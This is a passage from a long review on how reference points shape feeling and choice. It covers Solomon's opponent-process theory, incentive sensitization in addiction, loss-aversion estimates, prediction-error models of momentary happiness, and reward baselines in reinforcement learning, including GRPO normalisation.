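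A 1979 experiment by Bruce Overmier and colleagues comes closer to measuring the feeling itself. Dogs worked to avoid shocks, and the researchers used their rate of work as a measure of fear. Each dog also received 300 shocks in separate sessions, some followed immediately by a signal. A signal that had followed the last 40 shocks later cut the dogs' avoidance by about 40%, while one that had followed the first 40 slightly increased it. A signal that came before the shock raised avoidance by 75% after only 18 shocks, but had almost no effect after 300. So the fear shrank with repetition, and something that counteracted it grew.

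In 1978 Starr, who worked in Solomon's laboratory, studied what happens when something pleasant is taken away. Newly hatched ducklings become excited when they see a moving stand-in for their mother, and they give distress calls when it is removed. Each duckling saw the stand-in for six minutes in total. When this was split into twelve half-minutes with one-minute gaps, the calling increased until the ducklings spent about three quarters of the minute after each removal calling. With two-minute gaps the calling increased less, and with five-minute gaps it didn't increase at all. Ducklings that saw the stand-in for six minutes without a break called as much after its first removal as the one-minute group did after the twelfth. This makes it hard to argue that ducklings simply learn that calling brings the stand-in back.

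A simple drifting reference point would explain much of this, since it would rise over long or closely spaced visits and fall back during a long gap. Starr also separated ducklings from the stand-in for several days, until they stopped calling. When the visits resumed, the calling returned after fewer visits than it had taken the first time, which a simple drifting reference point would not explain. Some effect of the earlier visits had lasted, although the ducklings were also several days older. Starr measured only the distress, so his experiment doesn't show that the pleasure shrank.

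The human evidence in the review is weaker. Solomon and a colleague woke several newborns, let them suck on a bottle for a minute, and took it away. The babies cried for several minutes and then went back to sleep. Solomon calls this a "brief, incomplete experiment". He gives no counts and doesn't compare these babies with others woken without being given a bottle, who might also have cried.

The evidence on parachutists comes from reports by the psychologist Seymour Epstein. Soldiers are terrified on their first jump. They land looking stunned, then chatter happily for about ten minutes. After many jumps, the terror gives way to a thrill, and the elation afterwards often lasts two or three hours. Epstein had physiological recordings and photographs of the terror, but only descriptions of the elation. Selection is also a problem, because people who feel awful after their first jumps are less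 likely to make another fifty, although soldiers have less choice than hobbyists. Solomon also cites a psychiatrist who told him that his own "high" lasted eight hours, and a boy who was euphoric by the time he reached hospital after a lightning strike.

Tolerance and withdrawal are medically established in opiate users. Withdrawal signs tend to be the opposite of the drug's effects. Opioids narrow the pupils, for example, and withdrawal widens them, according to *The Dynorphin/-Opioid Receptor System at the Interface of Hyperalgesia/Hyperkatifeia and Addiction*. But Solomon's sequence of feelings, from rush and mild craving at first to contentment and "abstinence-agony" later, summarizes what users and clinicians describe.

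### How the end of a pleasure becomes something to escape

Solomon's main point is that repeating a pleasure creates an unpleasant state that did not exist before, and ending that state becomes a motive in its own right. A duckling that never saw a mother, for example, would never miss one. An opiate user can wait for withdrawal to pass, but another dose ends it faster. That dose also strengthens the opposing b-process, so the next withdrawal is worse.

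The after-reaction has to last long enough for the learner to find a way to relieve it. If an experimenter gives a laboratory dog a single sweet, the dog stares tensely at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest. The craving goes away by itself before the dog can learn to relieve it. Love is at the other extreme. In Solomon and Corbit's account, the early ecstasy settles into comfort over the years, but the potential for grief keeps growing.

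Activities that are unpleasant at first work differently. Someone who has never jumped from a plane feels no discomfort that a jump would relieve, so the first few jumps need some outside push, such as pressure from friends. After enough jumps, the fear is weak and the elation is strong enough to make the person want to jump again. Solomon calls all this "a puritan's theory" because pleasure eventually leads to some suffering, and suffering to some pleasure.

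A fixed-reward learner has no such mechanism, so practice can't make an empty-handed step any worse for the can-collecting robot.

### Attempts to test it

By 1980 every experiment from Solomon's group had agreed with the theory, and this worried him. "Perhaps it overexplains," he wrote. He proposed a sharper test. Under stress, the brain releases endorphins, its own opiate-like chemicals, and these might be the b-process for pain and fear. If so, naloxone, a drug that blocks opiates, should make an experienced sauna user find the heat as unbearable as a beginner does, and it should abruptly end the exhilaration afterwards. In early experiments, naloxone restored the effect of shocks that rats had got used to, but it didn't increase the pain people felt from cold water. Solomon replied, reasonably, that those people weren't used to the cold, so they had little b-process to block.

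Tests of human mood haven't settled the matter either. In *Does negative affect beget positive affect?*, Craig and Siegel (1979) gave students a mood checklist just before and just after a final exam. Bad feelings fell and good feelings rose, as the theory predicts. However, the exam may also have gone better than some students expected, and that prediction error would produce the same rise in good feelings. In *Induction of depressed mood* (1984), experimenters put randomly chosen people into a depressed mood and tracked how they felt afterwards. The results did not fully meet a strict set of criteria for an opponent process.

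Neither study provides much evidence about happiness over years. The curators of the World Database of Happiness, for example, exclude Sandvik, Diener and Larsen (1985), *The Opponent Process Theory and Affective Reactions*, from their archive of findings because it used no valid measure of happiness. Opponent processes that last minutes or hours could exist whether or not people adapt to marriage or disability.

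### When neutral itself sinks

In Solomon's version, the neutral point stays fixed, and a person returns to it once the b-process has faded. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues instead propose that heavy drug use recruits the brain's stress systems for so long that the neutral point itself moves down, which Koob calls *allostasis*. *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams* describes the idea this way: the pleasure and the after-reaction still occur, but both now lie below the original neutral point. In terms of reference points, the standard has risen with use and is very slow to come back down. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a review of addiction research, concludes that abstinence therefore feels bad rather than neutral to such a person.

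*Cognitive Neurodynamics of Affective Disorders* (2026) describes this in terms of control engineering. Its b-process is a delayed, smoothed copy of the a-process and has two parts, a fast one for ordinary withdrawal and a slow one that accumulates. If stimuli arrive before the b-process has recovered, mood drifts steadily downwards. A stronger and more persistent b-process produces a long slump with the time course of severe depression, even without a drug, and less damping produces slow swings like those of bipolar illness. The simulations show that one set of equations can produce all these curves, but not that patients' moods arise this way. Solomon's worry about overexplaining applies here too.

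Clinicians still use the theory. *Opponent Process Theory* (Gibson, Pearce and colleagues, 2025), a volume on the theory's clinical applications, attributes the persistence of addiction to a shift from seeking pleasure to avoiding pain, and uses this explanation to discuss how to prevent relapse.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, of the University of Michigan, think avoiding pain can't be the main cause of addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they point out that people often relapse months after detoxification, when withdrawal is over. By then, $b$ in the formula has returned to zero, so people take the drug again even though they have no withdrawal symptoms to escape. Cocaine is also addictive, although its withdrawal is fairly mild.

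Robinson and Berridge's own theory, from 1993, separates *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the pull of the reward and its cues. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues for years. Wanting grows, while liking stays the same or declines.

The separation between wanting and liking has good experimental support. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of some rats. These rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily, but when a sweet solution was put in their mouths, they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as other rats. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more eagerly without seeming to like it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. In another study,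 cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

If wanting and liking can change independently, a pleasure that has faded through adaptation may still drive behaviour as strongly as ever, and surveys of how people feel are an incomplete guide to what they will pursue.

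Solomon and Corbit could partly answer the point about relapse. They expected places and objects associated with withdrawal to trigger the b-process by themselves, so a former user who returned to his old surroundings might start to feel withdrawal again. Shepard Siegel's experiments on rats give this some support. Rats used to receiving morphine in a particular setting became unusually sensitive to pain when they got only salt water there, as though their bodies were countering a drug they hadn't received. But this doesn't explain why some people relapse without feeling bad, or why some work for a dose they can't feel.

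Opioids should fit the opponent-process theory best, because they cause strong tolerance and withdrawal. Critics of Robinson and Berridge argue that dopamine matters little for these drugs, citing two brain-scan studies in which heroin or a similar drug did not raise dopamine in dependent users. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that these users were on methadone and had taken it only a day before the scan, so tolerance could have hidden any sensitisation. In two other studies, opioids did raise dopamine in people who weren't dependent on them. The reply is plausible, since animals tend to show sensitisation only after days or weeks of abstinence. Testing it in humans would require scanning former heroin users well after withdrawal had ended.

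Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, and suggest that withdrawal may also increase wanting. Their sensitisation theory and the opponent-process theory can therefore both be partly right. Opponent processes explain why a familiar drug gives less pleasure and why going without it causes more distress, while sensitisation better explains why people who feel fine return to the drug.

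## Reference points and loss aversion in choice

Besides asking people how they feel, researchers can watch what they choose. Economists usually describe choices between gambles with prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky published a first version in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. Many economists still use those estimates. With them, the value of a gain or loss of $x$ dollars is

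$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The reference point, zero, is the student's position before the gamble. The exponent 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less the further it is from zero, for both gains and losses. The 2.25 is λ, the weight on losses relative to gains.

A coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 earns $25 on average. But $v(150)$ is 82.2 and $v(-100)$ is −129.5, which average to −23.6, so a person with these parameters refuses the bet. They would need a prize of about $251 to accept. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and shrink moderate and large ones. The weights barely change the value of this coin flip (−24.2 instead of −23.6), but they raise the necessary prize to about $274.

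The students were less cautious than that. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a prize would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202. For a possible loss of $25, it was $61. So λ = 2.25 is a parameter in a fitted curve, not the ratio of dollars that people demand. The choices were also hypothetical, since every student received a flat $25.

Another pair of questions from the experiment is better evidence for the reference point itself. In the first, the students considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and said how large the prize would have to be to make up for raising the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, an increase of $62. In the second, Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the amounts they had set, so that the worst outcome fell from a gain of $50 to a gain of $20. The students then wanted only $29 more in prize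 money, less than half of what they had wanted for the same $30 drop when it was a loss.

### Why total wealth can't explain it

Bernoulli's older theory also predicts that people will be cautious. If an extra dollar matters less to someone who is richer, losing $100 hurts a little more than winning $100 pleases. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this can't be why people refuse small favourable bets.

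Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. If only total wealth $w$ counts, with utility $u$, the refusal means that the gain adds no more utility than the loss takes away:

$$u(w+110) - u(w) \;\le\; u(w) - u(w-100)$$

Dollars are worth less as wealth grows. The left side is therefore at least 110 times the value of one more dollar at $w+110$, and the right side is at most 100 times the value of one more dollar at $w-100$. Writing $u'$ for the value of one more dollar,

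$$u'(w+110) \;\le\; \tfrac{10}{11}\,u'(w-100)$$

So a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value every time wealth rises by $210. These drops compound, so with $21,000 more, the same person would value an extra dollar less than they now value a hundredth of a cent. Any gain, however large, is worth at most 2,310 times what a dollar is worth to them now, and losing $1,680 would take away more value than that. They would therefore have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $1 billion. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to $1,000.

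Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so people who turn down the small one must have some other reason, such as loss aversion. A person with λ = 1.2 and an otherwise straight value function refuses to risk $100 to win $110, because the loss counts as $120, but will risk $1,000 to win $10,000. The kink in the value function moves with the person's current position, so caution about small bets doesn't build up into absurd caution about large ones.

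Rabin's proof applies only to utility of total wealth. Applying an ordinary curved utility function to the winnings from each bet, as if the person started from nothing each time, would avoid the absurdity, but it already measures outcomes from a reference point. Rabin's argument also assumes that people refuse small favourable bets over a wide range of wealth, and some later experiments cast doubt on that.

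### Mugs and lottery tickets

The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), a mug experiment at Cornell University helped make loss aversion an axiom of behavioural science. In such experiments, researchers give mugs to some participants, who then typically want a good deal more for a mug than the others will pay. Owners have no reason to like mugs more than the others do, so prospect theory explains the gap by the reference point. Selling a mug is a loss for its owner, while getting one is a gain for the buyer.

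The gap between selling and buying prices also appears with lottery tickets. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) asked 400 people for both a selling price and a buying price for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 20 experimental dollars. On average, they wanted 4.28 to sell it and would pay 2.47 to buy it.

David Gal got the usual result when he ran a version of the mug experiment in 2003, but he suspects that inertia explains it. People who aren't sure whether a mug is worth $3 or $6 may keep one they own until the offer passes $6, and may not buy one for more than $3, even if they give losses no extra weight. Collins (2019) reviews this critique in *The case against loss aversion* and also finds the endowment effect too ambiguous to support loss aversion.

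Participants may also misunderstand the task, or ask for a high price because sellers normally do. The ticket prices give some support for this, since even the buyers offered about twelve times the ticket's expected value of 0.20.

If loss aversion caused the gap between selling and buying prices, people with larger gaps should also be more reluctant to gamble. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation, 0.55. Zeif and Yechiam found 0.17 when they put the gambles in random order, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the gap. Noisy answers could lower the measured correlation, and prices for a ticket worth a fraction of a cent are probably noisy. But 52% of the same participants were willing to take a coin flip that won or lost $6, so as a group they showed a clear endowment effect and no loss aversion in gambles.

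### Where the reference point comes from

In most gambling experiments, the reference point is the status quo, meaning what the person had before the experimenter's offer. Outside the laboratory, it's often unclear what the reference point is. Small investors tend to keep shares that have fallen below their purchase price, and homeowners behave similarly, which suggests that the purchase price can serve as a reference point for a long time. The value function predicts this reluctance to accept a loss. A certain loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, while an even chance of losing $200 or nothing has a value of −119.1, so the person gambles in the hope of breaking even.

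Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person recently expected. In their model, a person who gets $c$ after expecting $r$ has utility

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \begin{cases} \eta\,[m(c)-m(r)] & \text{if } m(c) \ge m(r) \\ \eta\lambda\,[m(c)-m(r)] & \text{if } m(c) < m(r) \end{cases}$$

Here $m(c)$ is the ordinary satisfaction from the outcome, and $\eta$ is the weight given to gains and losses relative to that satisfaction. If the person thought several outcomes were possible, the model compares $c$ with each of them and averages the results, weighted by probability.

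The value of the earner's raise from 40,000 to 50,000 depends on what they expected. With pay in thousands, $m(c) = c$, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the new salary is worth 50 + 10 = 60 if they had expected to stay on 40,000. If their manager had promised 55,000, it is worth 50 − 2 × 5 = 40, because they count the shortfall as a loss despite the large raise.

Now suppose they thought 50,000 and 60,000 were equally likely. Getting 50,000 gives 50 − ½ × 2 × 10 = 40, and getting 60,000 gives 60 + ½ × 10 = 65. The average is 52.5, which is 2.5 below their average pay of 55. Uncertainty lowers the average even though their expectations were accurate, because a disappointment weighs twice as much as a pleasant surprise. With λ = 1 this reduction disappears, because the gain-loss term averages zero, as prediction errors do for a learner whose predictions are right on average.

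The model includes a term for the outcome itself, much like the mixed reward of Dubey and colleagues, so a person who fully expects a high salary still prefers it to a low one. It also explains why a shopkeeper doesn't feel each mug sold as a loss. The shopkeeper owns the mugs, so each sale would be a loss if the reference point were the status quo, but the shopkeeper expected to sell them.

Researchers can rarely observe what people expected, which makes the model hard to test. If a theorist can choose the reference point after seeing the behaviour, the model can fit almost anything, a problem Solomon saw in his own theory. The model is much easier to test when an experimenter controls the expectations.

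### How much more do losses weigh?

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The estimates had a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97, and about 94% were above 1. In the published version (2024), they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. They also found that few features of a study's design made much difference to its estimate.

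Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart used much stricter criteria, including only published experiments in which people chose between gambles with both gains and losses and for which they could get the raw data. This left 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them and got an average λ of 1.31. By Zeif and Yechiam's count, only six of the 19 datasets showed significant loss aversion.

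The lowest figure comes from Yechiam and Zeif (2025), who reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports their result: for gambles with gains and losses of equal size, in no particular order, λ was only 1.07, statistically indistinguishable from 1. Eldad Yechiam co-wrote both papers and has argued against small-stakes loss aversion for years, but he and Zeif had already tested the idea directly.

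Zeif and Yechiam criticize a common way of measuring λ, the weight a person gives to losses relative to gains. The researcher offers a list of coin flips with a fixed prize and a growing loss, for example a prize of $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. The person's λ is the prize divided by the first loss they refuse, so someone who accepts a $25 loss but refuses a $50 loss gets a λ of 100/50 = 2. Most of the losses on such a list are smaller than the prize, so careless answers also look like loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people who answered this list at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

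The order of the questions can also affect the estimate of λ. When losses grow steadily down the list, some people seem to accept only the best gamble, as if they were allowed to choose just one. For a $6 prize, putting the questions in random order lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32, though in a second task with a $100 prize the order made no difference. Wording has a smaller effect. If the options are "accept" and "reject", rejecting leaves things as they are, so people who prefer to do nothing look loss averse. With balanced lists and a $6 prize, λ was 1.00 with this wording and 0.84 when people chose between the gamble and "get 0".

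The table shows how many people accepted a coin flip in which they could win or lose the same amount. Each experiment had about 400 participants. "Balanced" means that the list included losses both smaller and larger than the prize.

| Win or lose | List | Share who took it | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Unbalanced | 22.8% | 1.46 |
| $6 | Balanced | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real money | Balanced | 68.5% | 0.64 |
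| $10 | Balanced | 63.8% | – |
| $20 | Balanced | 49.8% | about 1 |
| $40 | Balanced | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100 | Balanced | 33.5% | 1.64 |

Balancing and shuffling the list was enough to remove loss aversion at $6, but it came back between $20 and $40. Zeif and Yechiam conclude that λ keeps rising with the stakes, but their refusal rates don't support this very well, because people refused the $40 coin flip almost as often as the $100 one. Part of the rise in λ comes from the lists. A person who refused everything got the highest λ the list could register, which was 1.5 on the $6 list, 2 on the $40 list and 4 on the $100 list.

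The real-money result is also weaker than it looks. The experimenters gave participants $8 at the start, so anyone who lost $6 still had $2 more than before the experiment. If their reference point was the money they arrived with, none of them faced a loss.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, dispute the claim about small stakes more broadly. They object that such tests may confuse loss aversion with the curvature of the value function and the weighting of probabilities. This is possible, but in a coin flip over equal amounts, the curvature cancels out if it's the same for gains and losses. The 1992 decision weights, 0.42 for an even chance of a gain and 0.45 for an even chance of a loss, would make people look slightly more loss averse than they are. To hide real loss aversion at $6, differences in the weights or curvatures would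 need to have the opposite effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion depends on the amounts people have recently seen. Walasek and Stewart (2015) reported that loss aversion appeared when gains ranged up to $40 and losses only up to $20, and disappeared when both had the same range. André and De Langhe (2021) replied that this pattern came from how loss aversion was estimated, and shouldn't count as evidence that it can disappear.

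Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) point out that loss aversion varies considerably from person to person but is stable within each person over time. Group averages can hide this variation. If half of a group takes an even bet, everyone may be close to indifferent, or half may dislike losses while the other half enjoy gambling. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge agree that loss aversion is generally higher for larger stakes, and add that experience reduces it without removing it. In separate data, Busch (2024) found that people mostly gave losses more weight than gains, both when they read the odds and when they learned them by trying the gambles.

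The best estimate of λ for the average person seems to be close to 1 for a few dollars and about 1.5 for around $100. The figure of 2 fairly summarizes the published research, but many researchers used lists that push the estimate up, and it would be a poor guide to how someone will treat a $5 bet. Rabin's premise still holds at the larger stakes, where 55% of Zeif and Yechiam's participants refused an even chance of winning $100 or losing $70, although the bet earns $15 on average. Wealth alone can't sensibly explain their refusal if they would refuse the bet at any level of wealth.

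### Feelings about losses, and reference points without loss aversion

If losses weigh more in choices because they hurt more, people's ratings of their own feelings should show the same imbalance. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) describes the human evidence for this as mixed, dependent on how researchers ask, and weaker than the evidence from choices. In one experiment it cites, people rated how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, and their ratings were roughly as strong for gains as for losses. Zeif and Yechiam would expect little loss aversion in choices over such small amounts either, so the result doesn't prove that choices and feelings differ. Still, it makes a λ estimated from someone's choices an unreliable measure of how much more a loss hurts them than an equal gain pleases them.

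Prospect theory claims that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and separately that losses weigh more than equal gains. The second claim depends on the first, but the first could hold even if people weighed gains and losses equally. Most of the criticism above concerns only λ, the weight on losses relative to gains.

Some of the evidence for a reference point in the 1992 experiment does not depend on the loss-aversion coefficient, λ. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 the same as a certain gain of $36, and an even chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $42. Both amounts are smaller than the gamble's average outcome of $50, which means the student was cautious with gains but preferred to gamble with losses. All 25 students mostly followed this pattern when the chance of the gain or loss was at least even. Brown and colleagues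 note that when every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them equally and drops out of the comparison. The switch from caution to gambling at zero would therefore appear even if λ were 1.

Choices don't always reveal a reference point, however. If λ is 1 and the value function is straight, a reference point only subtracts the same amount from every option, so it doesn't change a person's choices, just as the extra 3 per step didn't change the can-collecting robot's. The people who were evenly split over a $20 coin flip may have been judging every outcome against what they already had, but their choices wouldn't show it as long as the reference point stayed fixed.

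## When a baseline changes what a learner aims for

Reference points rarely stay fixed, because people get used to what they have and revise what they expect. A moving baseline can leave a learner's goal unchanged, or it can make the learner turn down rewards it would otherwise take. Most baselines in the learning signal don't change the goal.

### A reward that stops being news

Researchers often call the prediction error the *temporal-difference error* because it compares predictions made at successive moments. Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. The learner initially predicts no reward when the bell rings. After each drop, it moves that prediction halfway towards the reward it received. For simplicity, this example leaves out discounting and assumes that bells are rare enough for the learner to predict roughly no reward while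 it waits for one.

| | 1st drop | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Then no juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when the bell rings | 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.88 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Error when the juice is due | +1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.13 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Learned value of the bell afterwards | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

By the tenth drop, the juice causes no prediction error, and the learned value of the bell is at its maximum. If the learner can choose between the bell and a buzzer that it has learned brings 0.6 of a drop, it picks the bell. It would still pick the bell after ten thousand drops, even though the error signal has adapted to the juice.

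*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) relates emotions to the temporal difference error. If emotions follow this error, they fade as a reward becomes familiar and turn into distress when it fails to arrive, even though the reward and its learned value stay the same.

The last column looks a little like an opponent process, since the letdown grows as the pleasure fades. But opponent-process and prediction-error theories differ when the end of an experience is predictable. Solomon's dogs received shocks that always lasted ten seconds. A dog that had learned the timing should have had no prediction error when the shock stopped, yet the drop in heart rate grew with repetition.

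### Dopamine and surprise

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how neuroscientists found this pattern in the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys fired more after an unexpected reward or an unexpected cue that predicted one. These neurons didn't react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* examines a similar shift in response from reward to cue in recordings of human brain waves.

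Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. An animal that already knows one cue predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue added to it, because the food is no longer a surprise. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

Dopamine doesn't match reward prediction error perfectly. Many dopamine neurons behave differently, and in some tasks dopamine rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value to the animal. Dopamine may therefore signal surprise in general, including surprise about reward. Rats with almost no dopamine still make expressions of pleasure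 at a sweet taste, so a fading dopamine response doesn't prove that the pleasure has faded.

### "How happy are you at this moment?"

To find out whether people's feelings follow prediction errors, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), had 26 people make 150 choices in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider from "very unhappy" to "very happy". The researchers fitted the answers with this formula:

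$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j\le t}\varphi^{\,t-j}\,\text{CR}_j + w_2\sum_{j\le t}\varphi^{\,t-j}\,\text{EV}_j + w_3\sum_{j\le t}\varphi^{\,t-j}\,\text{RPE}_j$$

CR is a certain reward the person chose, EV is the average value of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error when they saw the gamble's outcome. The forgetting factor $\varphi$ makes older events matter less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound received five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound received just now.

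The formula explained about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. On average, participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51, but their happiness fell from 60 to 54 on the 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones and found the same pattern among 18,420 players.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the weights from a laboratory version of the happiness model as about 0.52 for guaranteed rewards, 0.35 for a gamble's average value and 0.8 for prediction errors. An even chance of winning £2 or nothing is worth £1 on average, so winning adds 0.35 + 0.8 = 1.15 to happiness, and getting nothing adds 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. Higher expectations make people happier while they wait, but reduce their happiness by more than that once they learn the result.

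This isn't a pure prediction-error model, though. With these weights, someone who received a certain £1 on every trial would stay happier by 0.52/(1 − 0.61), or about 1.3, for as long as the payments lasted. The certain rewards may also have been pleasant surprises, since the players didn't know what the next trial would offer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about a reward they had expected for weeks.

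In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated surprise from reward more cleanly. In their game, 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. Players could see the randomly set prizes in advance, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness tracked errors in the predicted chance of winning more closely than errors in the predicted number of points. Only the errors about winning helped players learn, which fits the idea that momentary happiness is closer to a learning signal than to a running total of rewards.

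The main finding has held up. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the gambling task in four groups totalling about 1,100 people. In every group, prediction errors affected mood more strongly than the average value of the gambles. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to these errors. All these experiments measured mood over minutes and used small prizes, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a marriage or a disability.

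### An agent whose happiness is its prediction error

Daswani and Leike define an artificial agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error, which combines the payout with news about the future. Under this definition, an agent can be happy only because it was lucky or had expected too little. They prove that once an agent knows its world perfectly, its expected happiness is zero whatever policy it follows, because it no longer expects too little, and good and bad luck cancel out.

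Some algorithms learn how much the best policy would earn while following a worse one in order to explore. The definition measures such an agent's happiness at every step against the best policy, so once the agent has learned those values, its expected happiness is never above zero. An agent could be happy at every step if it fixed its predictions below the worst possible outcome, but it would no longer learn anything useful. Daswani and Leike note that an agent trying to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner.

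They tested the definition on the smartphone data. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' formula. Making the agent loss averse raised the figure to 0.60, but a rule that only added up recent rewards reached 0.59. The average trial was worth close to nothing, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly the same numbers. The test therefore couldn't distinguish the theories, and the laboratory experiments are better evidence.

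### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Many algorithms subtract baselines on purpose. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. It samples an action $y$ and pushes its log-probability, $\log \pi(y)$, up in proportion to the reward. If the algorithm first subtracts a number $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled action, the average push changes by a multiple of

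$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no push can raise all of them at once.

Suppose a policy picks action A, worth 11, or action B, worth 10, with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the chance of A. The push towards A is half the reward when the policy samples A and minus half the reward when it samples B. Without a baseline, each sample gives a push of +5.5 or −5, with an average of +0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward makes the push +0.25 every time, so the learner still aims for the same policy but its updates no longer swing back and forth.

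*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar baseline for tasks that never end. The simplest version keeps a running average of reward and subtracts it from each new reward. In one example, an agent cycles through three states and receives 3 on one of the three steps, so it averages 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. An agent learning these from scratch spends most of its effort on the 100 they have in common. Subtracting the average reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested a refined version on several algorithms and found average gains in reward of about 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm and the tasks.

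The running average follows the same formula as a reference point that drifts towards recent outcomes, but it counts as a learning baseline because the algorithm treats it as a constant when comparing actions. The algorithm therefore never lowers an action's value for raising the average that later rewards will be compared with. If the average is wrong by some amount $k$, every state's value is wrong by the same amount, $k/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

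### Why dividing by the spread is not

The group average used as a baseline in language model training includes the response being scored. This does no harm, although it seems to break the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the sampled action. For a group of eight responses, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the average of all eight gives exactly 7/8 of the result of subtracting the average of the other seven. The trainer can make up for this constant factor by changing the learning rate.

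The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick explain that, for right-or-wrong answers and large groups, the algorithm then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. This gives extra weight to improvements on very hard and very easy prompts.

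This can reverse which of two policies scores higher. Suppose one policy solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, while another solves them 50% and 10% of the time. The first has the higher average success rate, 31% against 30%, but the second scores higher on the arcsine scale, 1.11 against 1.03. A model that learns to solve every problem maximizes both goals, so the difference matters most when getting better at one kind of problem makes the model worse at another.

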